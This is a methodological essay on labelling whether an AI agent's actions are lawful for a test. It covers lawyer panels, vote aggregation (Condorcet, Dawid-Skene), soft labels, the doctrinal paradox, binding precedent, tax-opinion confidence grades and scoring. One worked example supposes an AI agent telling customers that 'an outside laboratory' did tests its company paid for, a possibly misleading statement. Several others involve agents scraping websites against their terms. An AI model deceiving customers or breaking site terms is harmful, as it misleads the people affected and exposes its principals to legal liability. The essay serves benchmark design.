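In the discussion, the lawyers notice that the item omits whether the agent was logged in. A and B had assumed it was, and C had assumed it wasn't. The tester adds that the agent was logged out, and the lawyers answer again. Much of the gap between their answers disappears, because it came from a badly written item. The rest is a real disagreement about how far the terms reach, so the item is contested.

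The tester should keep the lawyers' answers and reasons from both rounds. People on a panel give way to each other, as the São Paulo judges did. If the lawyers converge in the second round, their first answers and reasons help to show whether somebody corrected a mistake or just stopped arguing. Combining the answers into one label is a separate decision, and the tester can revisit it later only with the individual answers.

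An AI model can still help the panel by writing the best argument for each side before the first round. Using one model for both means that neither side has the better writer. After that round, a model can search for cases that everybody missed. If the tester also records the model's own answer, that answer belongs in a separate column with the model's name and version, so that anyone who later tests a related model can leave it out.

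## Combining several opinions into one label

A panel gives the tester several answers about each action, but most scoring programs need a single label. The tester can count votes, weight them, keep the whole distribution of answers, or hold separate votes on each part of the legal question. The same answers can produce different labels depending on the method.

### Majority vote

The usual argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently has the same probability p of choosing the correct one. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and approaches 1.

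With three lawyers who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that when each lawyer is right less than half the time, adding lawyers makes the majority vote less accurate. If most lawyers share a misreading of some statute and each is right 40% of the time, the majority of a panel of three is right 35.2% of the time, and the majority of a panel of five is right 31.7% of the time.

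Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, apply Condorcet's theorem to judges. They point out that the theorem covers judgements, not preferences. Someone who prefers meat doesn't contradict someone who prefers fish, but if they disagree about which is healthier, at least one of them is wrong. They also describe groups that stand in for a larger population, such as a test audience for a film. A panel is this kind of group when the label reports what competent lawyers believe. The panel's split then estimates how competent lawyers are divided, and a majority vote would discard most of that information. The theorem matters only for labels about what the law requires or what a court would decide, since lawyers can be wrong about those.

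Voters don't need equal skill, but large differences can make the majority less accurate than its best voter. Suppose a specialist is right 95% of the time and two generalists are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 88.9% of the time, so the tester would do better to ask the specialist alone.

### Shared training and shared sources

Lawyers' votes can fail to be independent even when the lawyers vote in secret and never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts or methods, make votes correlated. Lawyers who studied the same casebooks and read the same law firm's summary of the hiQ case will tend to make the same mistakes.

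Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels work from one shared body of evidence. Adding voters can correct misreadings of that evidence, but not flaws in the evidence itself. If every lawyer gets the same file and it omits the decisive case, even a panel of fifty may get the answer wrong. A shared file is still worth using, but somebody outside the panel should check it.

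Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses a standard model of copying. An "opinion leader" takes a view, and each voter adopts it with probability π and otherwise judges alone. For lawyers, the leader could be a respected treatise. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is π². Copying half the time gives a correlation of only 0.25, which sounds mild, but it removes most of the benefit of a larger panel. The figures below apply the model to lawyers who are each right 80% of the time:

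| Lawyers on the panel | Majority right if they are independent | Majority right if each copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 85.3% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | About 80% |

If each lawyer on a panel copies the same treatise half the time, and otherwise judges independently and is right 80% of the time, then each is right only 40% of the time when the treatise is wrong. The majority of a very large panel will then nearly always be wrong too. Members of real panels may influence each other in more complicated ways. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that groups with the same correlations between pairs of voters can have very different majority accuracy, so a tester can't correct for dependence with one number.

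### Weighting lawyers by estimated reliability

A weighted vote would solve the problem of the specialist and the two generalists. If voters are independent, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). That gives the specialist a weight of 2.94 and each generalist 0.85, so the specialist outvotes the two generalists combined.

The tester usually doesn't know how accurate each lawyer is. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate error rates without knowing the correct answers. They had patient records in mind, where the true entry may be unknown.

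Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) set out the model in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. It assumes that every item has one true class, here "lawful" or "unlawful", which nobody observes. The model has a prevalence for each class, meaning its share of all items, and an error matrix for each labeller. The matrix gives the probability of each answer for each true class, so it can describe a lawyer who rarely misses an unlawful action but often labels lawful ones unlawful. The model also assumes that the labellers' answers are independent given the true class.

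A program can then estimate everything in a loop:

1. It starts with a rough guess at each item's label, such as the share of votes for "unlawful".
2. It treats those guesses as the truth and calculates each lawyer's error matrix and the prevalence of each class.
3. It uses the matrices and the prevalence to recalculate the probability that each item is unlawful.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

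Suppose half of all actions are unlawful. Lawyers A and B each call 95% of unlawful actions unlawful, but also 40% of lawful ones. C calls 90% of unlawful actions unlawful and 10% of lawful ones. On one item, A and B answer "unlawful" and C answers "lawful". The probability of those three answers is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.090 if the action is unlawful and 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.144 if it is lawful. The probability that the action is unlawful is therefore 0.090 / (0.090 + 0.144), or about 39%, so the more likely label is "lawful", despite the majority. When the program next calculates error rates, it counts C's answer on this item as 0.61 of a correct answer.

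With few items, the loop can estimate a lawyer's error rate as exactly zero, which would let that lawyer's opinion alone decide a label. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by starting with a weak assumption about each labeller, roughly equivalent to having seen eight earlier ratings, 60% of them right.

The original model also assumes that each lawyer's error rates are the same on easy and hard items. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative called GLAD, which adds a difficulty score for each item. GLAD can represent an item as hard for lawyers, but it still assumes that each item has one true answer.

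### What a 4–1 vote is worth

Suppose four lawyers answer "unlawful" and one answers "lawful", and each is right 80% of the time. If they err independently, each "unlawful" vote multiplies the odds of "unlawful" by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the "lawful" vote divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, the final odds of "unlawful" are 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. A 3–0 vote gives the same figure, although most lawyers would see a dissent as a sign of a harder question.

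The 98.5% figure is too high for several reasons. If the lawyers copy a shared source half the time, as in Karge's model, it falls to 84.2%. It also falls if the 80% accuracy is an average over clear and contested items. Suppose lawyers are right 98% of the time on half the items and 62% of the time on the rest. About 79% of 4–1 votes then come from contested items, and the majority is right in only 85% of all 4–1 votes, even without copying. The original 98.5% also falls, to 87.7%, if only one action in ten is unlawful.

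Better weights don't do much about shared mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if the models had made their mistakes independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimated the number of effective votes from the number of judges k and the average correlation φ between their errors:

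effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The panel's nine AI models (k = 9) made errors with a correlation of φ = 0.391, so together they were worth 2.18 independent votes. The Dawid-Skene method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent performance, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. Lawyers may be less alike than AI models, but the same formula applies to them. Five lawyers whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 are worth 2.5 independent votes.

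Dependence can also make the wrong people look reliable. Torrance (1994), in a thesis on this type of model in medical testing, found that it usually underestimates the error rates of observers who depend on each other and overestimates those of independent observers in the same group. On a legal panel, the four lawyers who relied on the same treatise would look more accurate than the one who read the cases. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three labellers in which wrongly assuming independence produces the opposite label with near-certainty, even when the program is given each labeller's accuracy. The paper's method, which models the dependence, did better than the classical ones on three datasets, none of which concerned law.

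### When the minority is right

A deeper problem with the Dawid-Skene model is that it counts a different reading of the law as an error. Suppose five lawyers label 100 actions, 20 of which involve scraping public pages without logging in. Four lawyers think the website's terms forbid this. The fifth reads the terms as covering only logged-in users, as the court did in *Meta v. Bright Data*, and agrees with the others about the remaining 80 actions. The model will record about 20 errors for the fifth lawyer and almost none for the rest. It will then give the fifth less weight on every item, including any where only that lawyer spotted the problem. If an appeals court later adopts the fifth lawyer's reading, 20 labels to which the model gave near-certain probabilities will be wrong.

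The program estimates labellers' reliability from how much they agree with each other, so it can't distinguish a sound minority view from carelessness. It also reports a probability for the "true" class of every contested item, even if Hart is right that some of them have no correct answer yet. This probability only measures how well an answer fits the votes of people who usually agree with each other.

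The model is better suited to questions where most disagreements come from careless mistakes, such as whether a document bans scraping. For contested items, a tester who wants to give some lawyers more weight should base the weights on something other than agreement, such as how well each lawyer has predicted actual rulings.

### Keeping the split

A soft label records the disagreement instead of picking one side. The simplest version is the share of votes, so a 4–1 vote for "unlawful" becomes 0.8. This estimates the proportion of competent lawyers who would call the action unlawful, whereas the 98.5% calculated earlier from the same votes was the probability that the majority was right.

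Five lawyers are a small sample, so a 5–0 vote shouldn't become a label of 1. One simple correction adds one imaginary vote to each side before calculating the share of votes. A 5–0 vote then gives 6/7, or 0.86, and a 4–1 vote gives 5/7, or 0.71.

Courts sometimes publish the votes a tester needs. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) presents SV-ECHR, a dataset of votes from about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The court records how many judges found a violation of each article of the European Convention on Human Rights, so each split is about a specific legal question. A committee of three judges handles cases under well-established law, a chamber of seven hears most others, and a Grand Chamber of 17 hears some cases on referral. If a chamber votes 6–1 for a violation, the soft label is 6/7, or about 0.86.

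Only about 7% of the 17,604 combinations of case and article had a split vote, and around 60% of the splits in chambers had a single dissenter. As on other panels, the judges vote after discussion, so some disagreement may not show in the votes.

Xu and colleagues also classify the reasons why judges disagree. Their categories carry over well to legality labels, with some invented examples:

| Source of disagreement | Example in a legality test |
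|---|---|
| Ambiguity: the law supports more than one outcome | Does a shopping assistant "access" the store's computers? |
| Narrative complexity: the account of the facts is long or unclear | The item describes several accounts and doesn't say which one the agent used |
| Specific context: social or political circumstances with no settled legal treatment | The scraped profiles belong to refugees |
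| Noise: slips and careless answers | A lawyer ticks the wrong box |
| Subjectivity: values and legal culture | A lawyer gives privacy more weight than colleagues do |
| Change over time: in the judge or in the law | A lawyer labels some items before a new ruling and some after it |

The researchers tested some of these categories by looking for features of cases with more evenly divided votes. Judges split more evenly in cases against countries with strong democratic reputations and in cases with vulnerable applicants. The result for vulnerable applicants is less certain, because the paper reports a p-value of 0.006 alongside a t-statistic of 1.89, which would normally give a p-value of about 0.06. The researchers had expected the court's designated "key cases" to be more divisive, but these showed slightly less disagreement, perhaps because the court prefers to give that status to cases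 on which its judges agreed.

LegalBERT, a small language model trained to predict violations, had an accuracy score (F1) of 53.7 out of 100 on split cases, compared with 69.3 on unanimous ones. But among the split cases, the hardest for the model were not noticeably the most evenly divided.

On split cases, LegalBERT's probabilities differed from the judges' vote shares by an average of 41.0 percentage points. Training on soft labels only reduced this gap to 40.7 points, and it lowered the F1 score on those cases to 46.2. Another method made all of the model's predictions less confident. This brought its confidence much closer to its accuracy and reduced the gap on split cases to 28.3 points, but increased the gap on unanimous cases from 25.1 to 37.2. A model's confidence can therefore match its overall accuracy without indicating which cases divide judges. The test set had only 112 split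 votes, and LegalBERT is far weaker than current models, so these results are little guide to how well current models could do.

### Averaging probabilities

If the lawyers give probabilities instead of votes, the tester can average them directly, or average their log-odds and convert the result back into a probability. The two methods give nearly the same result when the probabilities are near 0.5. In the scraping example, the second-round answers were 0.55, 0.65 and 0.30, and both methods give 0.50.

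The methods differ when somebody is nearly certain:

| Three lawyers' answers | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 1 | 0.73 | 1 |

Averaging log-odds gives extreme answers a lot of weight. That is useful if the confident lawyer has found a controlling case, but harmful if the lawyer is just overconfident, as the American litigators in the earlier study were. Few lawyers can reliably tell 0.99 from 0.999, and a single answer of 1 settles the label whatever the other lawyers say. A tester who uses this method should limit answers to a range such as 0.02 to 0.98.

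Suppose a new ruling doubles the odds that an action is unlawful, and every lawyer agrees that it does. One advantage of averaging log-odds is that the tester gets the same label whether they update each lawyer's answer before averaging or update the average itself. If the tester averages the probabilities directly, the order can change the label. For example, answers of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.82 if the tester averages first and 0.81 if the tester updates first.

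Direct averaging is exactly right when the panel consists of the judges who might hear a case, the court will pick one of them at random, and each judge gives the probability that they would rule against the scraper. The plain average is then the probability that the scraper loses.

Neither average moves closer to 0 or 1 when people agree, so three lawyers who each say 0.7 produce a label of 0.7. If each lawyer had separate evidence, the tester should instead add their log-odds, which gives 0.93 when starting from even odds. But lawyers who read the same file mostly have the same evidence, so adding would count it three times.

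For most legal panels, the plain average seems the safer default. The tester should publish the individual answers with it, since answers of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. In the first case all three lawyers are unsure, while in the second two are confident and disagree.

### Voting on elements or on the result

Many legal questions have several elements, and every one of them must be present. Suppose a company pays a laboratory to test its product, and its AI agent tells customers that "an outside laboratory carried out the tests". Three lawyers consider whether this is fraud, using a simplified list of elements:

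| | Misleading statement? | Important to customers? | Intent to deceive? | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lawyer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each element of fraud passes by two votes to one, so a tester who combines the element votes would label the action "fraud", even though all three lawyers say it isn't.

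In an example from Kornhauser and Sager's *The Many as One* (2004), three judges decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant breached it. A majority answers yes to each question, but only one judge answers yes to both and would hold the defendant liable. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox.

One argument for recording the result is that no lawyer on the panel would defend the label "fraud". If the label is meant to record what lawyers believe, "not fraud" is correct. "Not fraud" is also the better prediction of how a panel of judges would rule, because American appeal judges normally vote on the outcome, each following their own reasoning. Lawyers can also vote on a result even if they disagree about which elements the law requires.

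Recording votes on each element shows where lawyers disagree and makes the labels easier to update. If a court later rules that customers do care who pays for product tests, the tester can change one column. Voting on elements can also be more accurate. Suppose three lawyers are each right about each element 80% of the time, independently. When an action is fraud, each lawyer recognizes all three elements only 51% of the time. A majority vote on the result is then right 52% of the time, while separate votes on the elements are right 72% of the time. When exactly one element is missing, voting on the result does slightly better, at 96% compared with 92%.

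Those numbers depend on the lawyers' mistakes being independent, and they don't justify labelling the example simply as "fraud". Suppose that, before the vote, each element was equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the others. If lawyers who are each right 80% of the time vote 2–1 that an element is present, the probability that it is present is 80%. The probability that all three are present, making the act fraud, is then only 0.8³, or about 51%.

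Kornhauser and Sager (1993) argue in *The One and the Many* that neither way of counting is always better. They want judges who face the paradox to discuss it and hold a "metavote" on which method to use, considering whether the result or the reasons matter more, how serious the consequences are and whether the issues are independent. A tester should choose the method before seeing the answers, because choosing afterwards would let them pick the label they prefer. It takes little effort to collect both sets of votes, use the result as the main label for forecasts and lawyers' opinions, and mark every item where the two disagree as contested.

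More consistent labellers won't necessarily solve problems like this. *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts* (Miller and Rachmilevitch, 2024) proves that, under standard assumptions about group choice, no voting rule can guarantee that a court becomes more consistent when its judges do.

### Why a binding precedent is not one more vote

Recording the rulings in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity as a 3–1 vote, with the trial judge in the minority, would misrepresent how the case was decided. If the appeal judges had split two to one, the four judges would have been evenly divided, but Perplexity would still have won. A precedent's authority over lower courts doesn't depend on its margin either, so the Supreme Court's 5–4 decision against Wayfair binds them as fully as a unanimous one would.

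A lawyer's vote is evidence about the answer, but a binding precedent largely determines the answer for the courts that have to follow it, even if most lawyers think it is wrong. Entering the precedent as another labeller in a Dawid-Skene model would be a mistake, because the model could estimate a high error rate for the court when it disagrees with the lawyers.

Suppose a test item describes an assistant much like Perplexity's, and the label forecasts how a federal trial judge in California would rule under the CFAA. Three of five lawyers think the Ninth Circuit got "access" wrong and that the company behind the assistant breaks the law. Counting votes gives 0.6 for "unlawful". But the trial judge has to follow the Ninth Circuit where its ruling applies, so the panel should estimate how likely it is to cover this assistant. If the lawyers' average answer is 0.8, and the chance of an "unlawful"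 ruling is 0.05 if the precedent applies and 0.6 if it doesn't, the forecast is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16

The 0.05 is there because the Ninth Circuit's ruling was preliminary. If the label instead forecast a Supreme Court decision, that ruling would not be binding, and the lawyers' doubts about it would matter much more.

Lawyers can also disagree about which parts of an opinion are binding. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) notes that the Supreme Court has variously described a case's holding as the link between its facts and its outcome, the main reason for the outcome, anything the outcome depended on, or any step in the court's reasoning. The Ninth Circuit takes a broader view than many courts. If one of its panels carefully resolves a relevant legal issue in a published opinion, later panels generally have to follow that resolution, even if the first panel could have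 decided the case without addressing the issue. A label based on a precedent should therefore include the exact proposition drawn from the case.

Rulings that don't bind the court, such as those from another circuit, are ordinary evidence and belong in the file that every lawyer reads before answering. Adding them to the tally of votes afterwards would count them twice, because they have already influenced the lawyers' answers.

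## Grades of legal confidence that lawyers already use

Lawyers rarely put a number such as 0.16 on a legal question, but they grade their doubt in words, and some fields have standardized those words. If the words had stable meanings, a tester could use them as label categories.

### Tax opinions

American tax lawyers grade their confidence on an unusually detailed scale. A client who wants to claim a deduction that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) might reject can pay for a formal opinion on how strong the claim is. From weakest to strongest, the main grades are "reasonable basis", "substantial authority", "more likely than not", "should" and "will". Rothman (2011) explains in *Tax Opinion Practice* that tax lawyers are careful not to use these terms interchangeably.

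Federal regulations define three of the grades. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a position has a reasonable basis only if it is significantly better than frivolous, so a "merely arguable" claim fails. Under the current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial understatement of income tax*, a position has substantial authority if the weight of the authorities for it is substantial relative to the weight of those against it. The same rule treats a position as more likely than not correct if its chance of being upheld is greater than 50%.

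Lawyers use "should" and "will" as confidence levels only by custom. Smith notes in *Tax opinion confidence levels* that "should" has no direct basis in the tax code or the regulations. In a "should" opinion, the lawyer is predicting the result, not recommending it. Rothman takes "will" to mean that there is no material risk of being wrong, and "should" to mean fairly high confidence with a risk that still matters.

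The law defines these grades because penalties depend on them. Suppose somebody's tax return shows $30,000 of tax, and a court decides that the correct amount was $40,000. The taxpayer owes the missing $10,000 however good the argument was. The taxpayer normally also owes a 20% penalty, here $2,000, but avoids it if the position had substantial authority, or if it had a reasonable basis and the return disclosed it. (The rules for tax shelters are stricter.) An honest and reasonable misunderstanding of the law can also excuse the penalty, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

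Practitioners attach percentages to these grades, though often reluctantly. Rothman estimated the average figures that experienced tax lawyers would give if forced to answer. The IRS's *Director, Office of Professional Responsibility v. John M. Sykes, III* records another set, which a tax partner gave at a 2007 hearing. *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable*, an article by the law firm Wood LLP, gives a third.

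| Grade | Source of its meaning | Rothman | Tax partner | Wood LLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | Regulation | 20–30% | 25% | About 33% |
| Substantial authority | Regulation | 35–40% | About 40% | About 40% |
| More likely than not | Regulation | Over 50% | At least 51% | Over 50% |
| Should | Custom | 70–75% | 75–80% | About 60% |
| Will | Custom | 90–95% or more | About 95% | "Nearly assured" |

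These statements come from three practitioners, not a survey. The practitioners agree closely on the middle of the scale, but their figures for "should" range from 60% to 80%. Wood LLP's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* is also inconsistent, putting "reasonable basis" at 20% or 25%.

Some tax lawyers think that one side of a yes-or-no question must always reach the grade "more likely than not". Others, including Rothman, think that some questions are too close to call because the authorities give a lawyer no basis for choosing. If a transaction has three possible legal descriptions with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, none is more likely than not to be correct.

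### Lawsuits in company accounts

Under American accounting standards, a company's possible loss from a lawsuit is "probable" if it is likely to occur, "remote" if the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" if it falls in between. The company has to record a probable loss in its accounts if it can reasonably estimate the amount. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes the lawsuit in the notes to the accounts. It can usually leave out a remote one.

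The standards attach no percentages to these words. Under international accounting standards, "probable" means more likely than not, which is generally a lower threshold than the American one. When lawyers answer auditors' questions about a lawsuit, the American Bar Association's 1975 policy lets them call a loss probable only if the client's chance of winning is slight and it is extremely doubtful that the other side will fail. A lawyer may therefore decline to call a loss probable even when an accountant would call it that.

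The accounting scale measures expected losses, so it is a poor source of legality labels. A company may expect to pay a settlement even though it did nothing unlawful. Another may have broken its contracts with a thousand website owners and have nothing to disclose, because companies generally do not have to disclose a claim that nobody has made unless somebody will probably make it.

The accounting rule for doubtful tax positions is closer to what a tester needs. According to Rothman, the company must assume that the tax authority will examine the position and know all the relevant facts. O'Keefe's idealized legal dispute involves much the same assumption.

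### Unlawful, but not clearly unlawful

Courts also have to grade how clear the law is, because some doctrines make the result depend on it. Three American doctrines do this, each with a different effect on a contested question.

Under qualified immunity, someone who seeks damages from a government official for violating the Constitution has to show that the official broke the law and that the unlawfulness was "clearly established" at the time. In *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), a police sergeant had used a painful wristlock to lift a protester who refused to leave Vermont's state capitol. An appeals court let her case go to a jury because it thought one of its earlier decisions had clearly established that gratuitous use of this hold on a passive protester was excessive force. The Supreme Court reversed, over three dissents, because precedent has to put the question "beyond debate" and the earlier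 case had involved rougher conduct with no sign of a warning.

The majority never decided whether the wristlock was lawful. Courts used to have to answer that question first, but *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009) ended the requirement, as *Rethinking the Order of Battle in Constitutional Torts* (Leong, 2011) recounts. A tester who labelled the wristlock "lawful" because the officer won would be adding a conclusion that the court had avoided. When courts skip the question, the answer also stays unclear for the next case.

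The legal scholar Armacost defends immunity by treating the law's clarity as a proxy for fault, because an official who breaks a clear rule should have known better, while one who breaks an unclear rule may be blameless. Hessick and Richardson (2021) object that the "clearly established" test devalues rights whose boundaries are vague, such as those under the Fourth Amendment, which covers searches and police use of force. Perry (2026) argues that judges have no workable way to apply the test, and compares it with the search for ambiguity in statutes that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, when it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

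The rule of lenity goes further than immunity because, when a criminal statute is ambiguous enough for the rule to apply, the conduct is not a crime. Judges disagree about how much ambiguity is enough. In *Wooden v. United States* (2022), Justice Neil Gorsuch wanted lenity to apply whenever a reasonable doubt remained after the usual methods of interpretation, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have kept it for "grievous" ambiguity. Gorsuch could therefore label conduct lawful that Kavanaugh would label unlawful, even if they had the same doubt about the statute's meaning.

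Under the rule against vague criminal laws, a court refuses to enforce a law that gives ordinary people no fair notice of what it forbids or leaves enforcement to the whims of the police. In *United States v. Drew* (2009), a jury convicted a woman under the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking statute, over a fake MySpace profile that broke the site's terms. The trial judge threw out the conviction because the statute would be too vague if it made every deliberate breach of a website's terms a crime. Breaking the terms could still be a breach of contract, so the ruling supports a label of "lawful" only under the CFAA.

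### What standard of proof a legal claim has to meet

In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man who had offered to trade a gun for cocaine faced a long extra sentence if he had "used" a firearm in a drug crime. Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he made the offer. Whether a trade counts as "use" was a question of law, and six of the nine justices were enough to decide that it does.

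Lawson (1996), in *Legal Indeterminacy: Its Cause and Cure*, asks why courts have explicit standards of proof for facts and almost none for law. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that somebody pulled a trigger. That is enough to establish the fact in a civil case but not in a criminal one. Lawson argues that whether lawyers can call a legal answer established similarly depends on how uncertain they are and how much certainty they demand.

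The lowest standard requires only that an answer be more likely to be right than any alternative. Nearly every legal question has an answer by that standard, but the answer may be a bad one. Lawson imagines six readings of a clause, one with a 17% chance of being right and the others with about 16.5% each, so the best reading is still 83% likely to be wrong. At the other extreme, if lawyers had to prove every reading beyond reasonable doubt, hardly any interesting clause in the Constitution would have an established meaning.

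Lawson calls a question indeterminate when no answer meets the chosen standard of proof. This differs from measuring indeterminacy as the share of cases in which the law requires no particular result, because raising the standard can make more questions indeterminate in Lawson's sense without changing what the law requires.

Lawson argues that judges can decide a case even when neither answer to a legal question meets a demanding standard. Courts already handle unproven facts by giving one side the burden of proof, and they can do the same for legal questions, so that the side with the burden loses. He treats the modern rule of lenity as placing such a burden on the government.

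Lawson doesn't say which standard is correct, since he considers the choice a value judgement. Schaerer proposes that courts accept a reading of a statute if it is more likely than not to be correct, but demand clear and convincing evidence for a reading of the Constitution, because voters can't easily undo a mistake about the Constitution.

A tester also has to choose how much confidence a label requires. If a panel thinks an action is 60% likely to be unlawful, "unlawful" is the better of the two labels, but it would not meet a 90% standard. The tester should therefore report the standard each label met.

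### Do the words mean the same to everyone?

Studies outside tax law suggest that people attach very different odds to the same phrase. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked colleagues what odds they had meant, and the answers ran from 20% to 80%. Official definitions help only a little. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed people sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, which define "very likely" as a chance above 90%. Readers tended to give lower figures, even with the definitions available. Putting the range in the sentence itself brought answers closer to the official definitions.

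Law students' views on whether a statute is clear also depend on what they want the law to be. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, asked nearly 1,000 law students about statutes. The students' policy preferences strongly biased their answers when they were asked whether a statute was ambiguous. The bias did not appear when they were asked whether ordinary readers would agree about its meaning.

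In *Clarity Doctrines*, Re (2019) similarly distinguishes a judge's own certainty from the predictability of other people's answers. An expert may solve a puzzle quickly and with certainty even though most people would get it wrong. Re also warns that a phrase like "80–20" could mean several things, even a tally of the arguments. A label of 0.7 also has several possible meanings. Judge Frank Easterbrook put the objection more bluntly: "There is no metric for clarity" (quoted in *How Clear is “Clear”?*). That is a good reason not to copy the word "clear" from judgments.

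Even a standardized phrase can change meaning when the people using it have a stake in the answer. Until 1985, the American Bar Association let lawyers advise a client to claim a tax position that had a "reasonable basis". It then changed the standard to a "realistic possibility of success", because many lawyers had come to treat almost any colourable argument as a reasonable basis. Regulations later defined the new phrase as roughly a one-in-three chance.

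### Advising a client and judging an action

The tax scale has some features worth copying. The lawyer must consider authorities on both sides and ignore the chance that nobody will audit the return. Neither the taxpayer's belief nor another lawyer's opinion creates substantial authority, though the sources behind that opinion can count. The rule also specifies when the authority must exist.

As a set of labels, though, the scale has serious faults. It measures support for the client's side, so "substantial authority" sounds reassuring even when the client will probably lose. Opposite positions can both have substantial authority, so a tester could give "lawful" and "unlawful" the same grade. Partway up, the scale also switches from measuring the weight of the legal sources to forecasting the outcome. An older version of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial authority*,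 explicitly defined "more likely than not" as the likelihood of being upheld in litigation.

These faults follow from the purpose of the scale. The *Levels of Confidence for Tax Return Positions Chart* (2019), from the accountants' body AICPA, describes a level of confidence as the authority needed to avoid the relevant penalty. Clients also buy opinions for comfort and as a form of insurance, according to the UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022). A tester instead needs to know whether the action was unlawful, and can record any excuse or immunity separately.

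### A short set of categories

A better set of legality labels would treat "lawful" and "unlawful" alike and give every label a range of probabilities. In the proposal below, the number is the probability that a federal trial judge in California would find a violation if somebody brought the case. The cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.70 roughly follow the tax lawyers' "will" and "should". The placements are illustrations, not legal findings.

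| Category | Probability of a violation | Website example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly unlawful | 0.95 or more | CFAA: the agent enters the owner's private server with a stolen password |
| Probably unlawful | 0.70 to just under 0.95 | Contract: the agent is logged in to an account whose terms forbid automated collection |
| Too close to call | Between 0.30 and 0.70 | Contract: the user accepted the same terms, but the agent collects public pages while logged out |
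| Probably lawful | Above 0.05, up to 0.30 | CFAA: the agent collects pages that anyone can view |
| Clearly lawful | 0.05 or less | Contract: the site has no terms, and the user has no account or other agreement with the owner |
| Facts missing | None yet | Contract: the item omits whether the agent was logged in |

The tester should publish the probability with the category's name, partly because 0.69 and 0.71 fall in different categories but hardly differ. Keeping the number also lets the tester decide later how each category counts toward a score.

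Whether lawyers disagreed needs its own entry, because "contested" and "too close to call" mean different things. The item about the logged-out agent is both, because the three lawyers' answers averaged 0.50 and they disagreed about which result was more likely. An item on which every lawyer is unsure is too close to call but not contested. An item can also be both probably unlawful and contested, if one lawyer in five firmly rejects the majority's answer.

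For the two "clearly" categories, the labeller should also have to name a binding decision on similar facts or a rule whose words plainly cover the action. Requiring a similar decided case, as the Supreme Court usually does for immunity, would be too strict, because some actions have no precedent only because they are too obviously illegal to dispute. Judge Richard Posner pointed out that nobody had ever sued welfare officials for selling foster children into slavery, but that officials who did so would not be immune just because there was no earlier case.

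The tester should assign a category to each legal question separately. If the agent is logged in while it collects the public profile pages, the collection is probably lawful under the CFAA but probably a breach of contract. Averaging the two categories into "too close to call" would be wrong for both questions.

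## Scoring models and reporting results when labels are uncertain

After a panel has labelled an agent's actions, the tester still has to turn the labels into a score. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions while collecting data from websites. For each one, five lawyers say whether a federal trial judge in California would find a breach of contract if the website's owner sued. The lawyers agree that 30 actions are clearly unlawful and 130 are clearly lawful, and they split on the other 40. (The numbers are invented.)

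If all 40 contested actions are lawful, the violation rate is 30/200, or 15%. If they are all unlawful, it is 70/200, or 35%. Without further assumptions, the tester can't narrow that range.

### Five ways to count the same actions

Reporting a single number requires a rule for the contested actions. Most of the lawyers answer "unlawful" on 25 of the 40 (10 by 4–1 and 15 by 3–2) and "lawful" on the other 15 (10 by 3–2 and 5 by 4–1). The average share of votes for "unlawful" on a contested action is 0.55.

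| Which contested actions count as violations | Violations | Rate | What the rate means |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15% | The lowest rate that fits the clear labels |
| Those with at least four "unlawful" votes | 40 | 20% | The share that a large majority of the panel calls unlawful |
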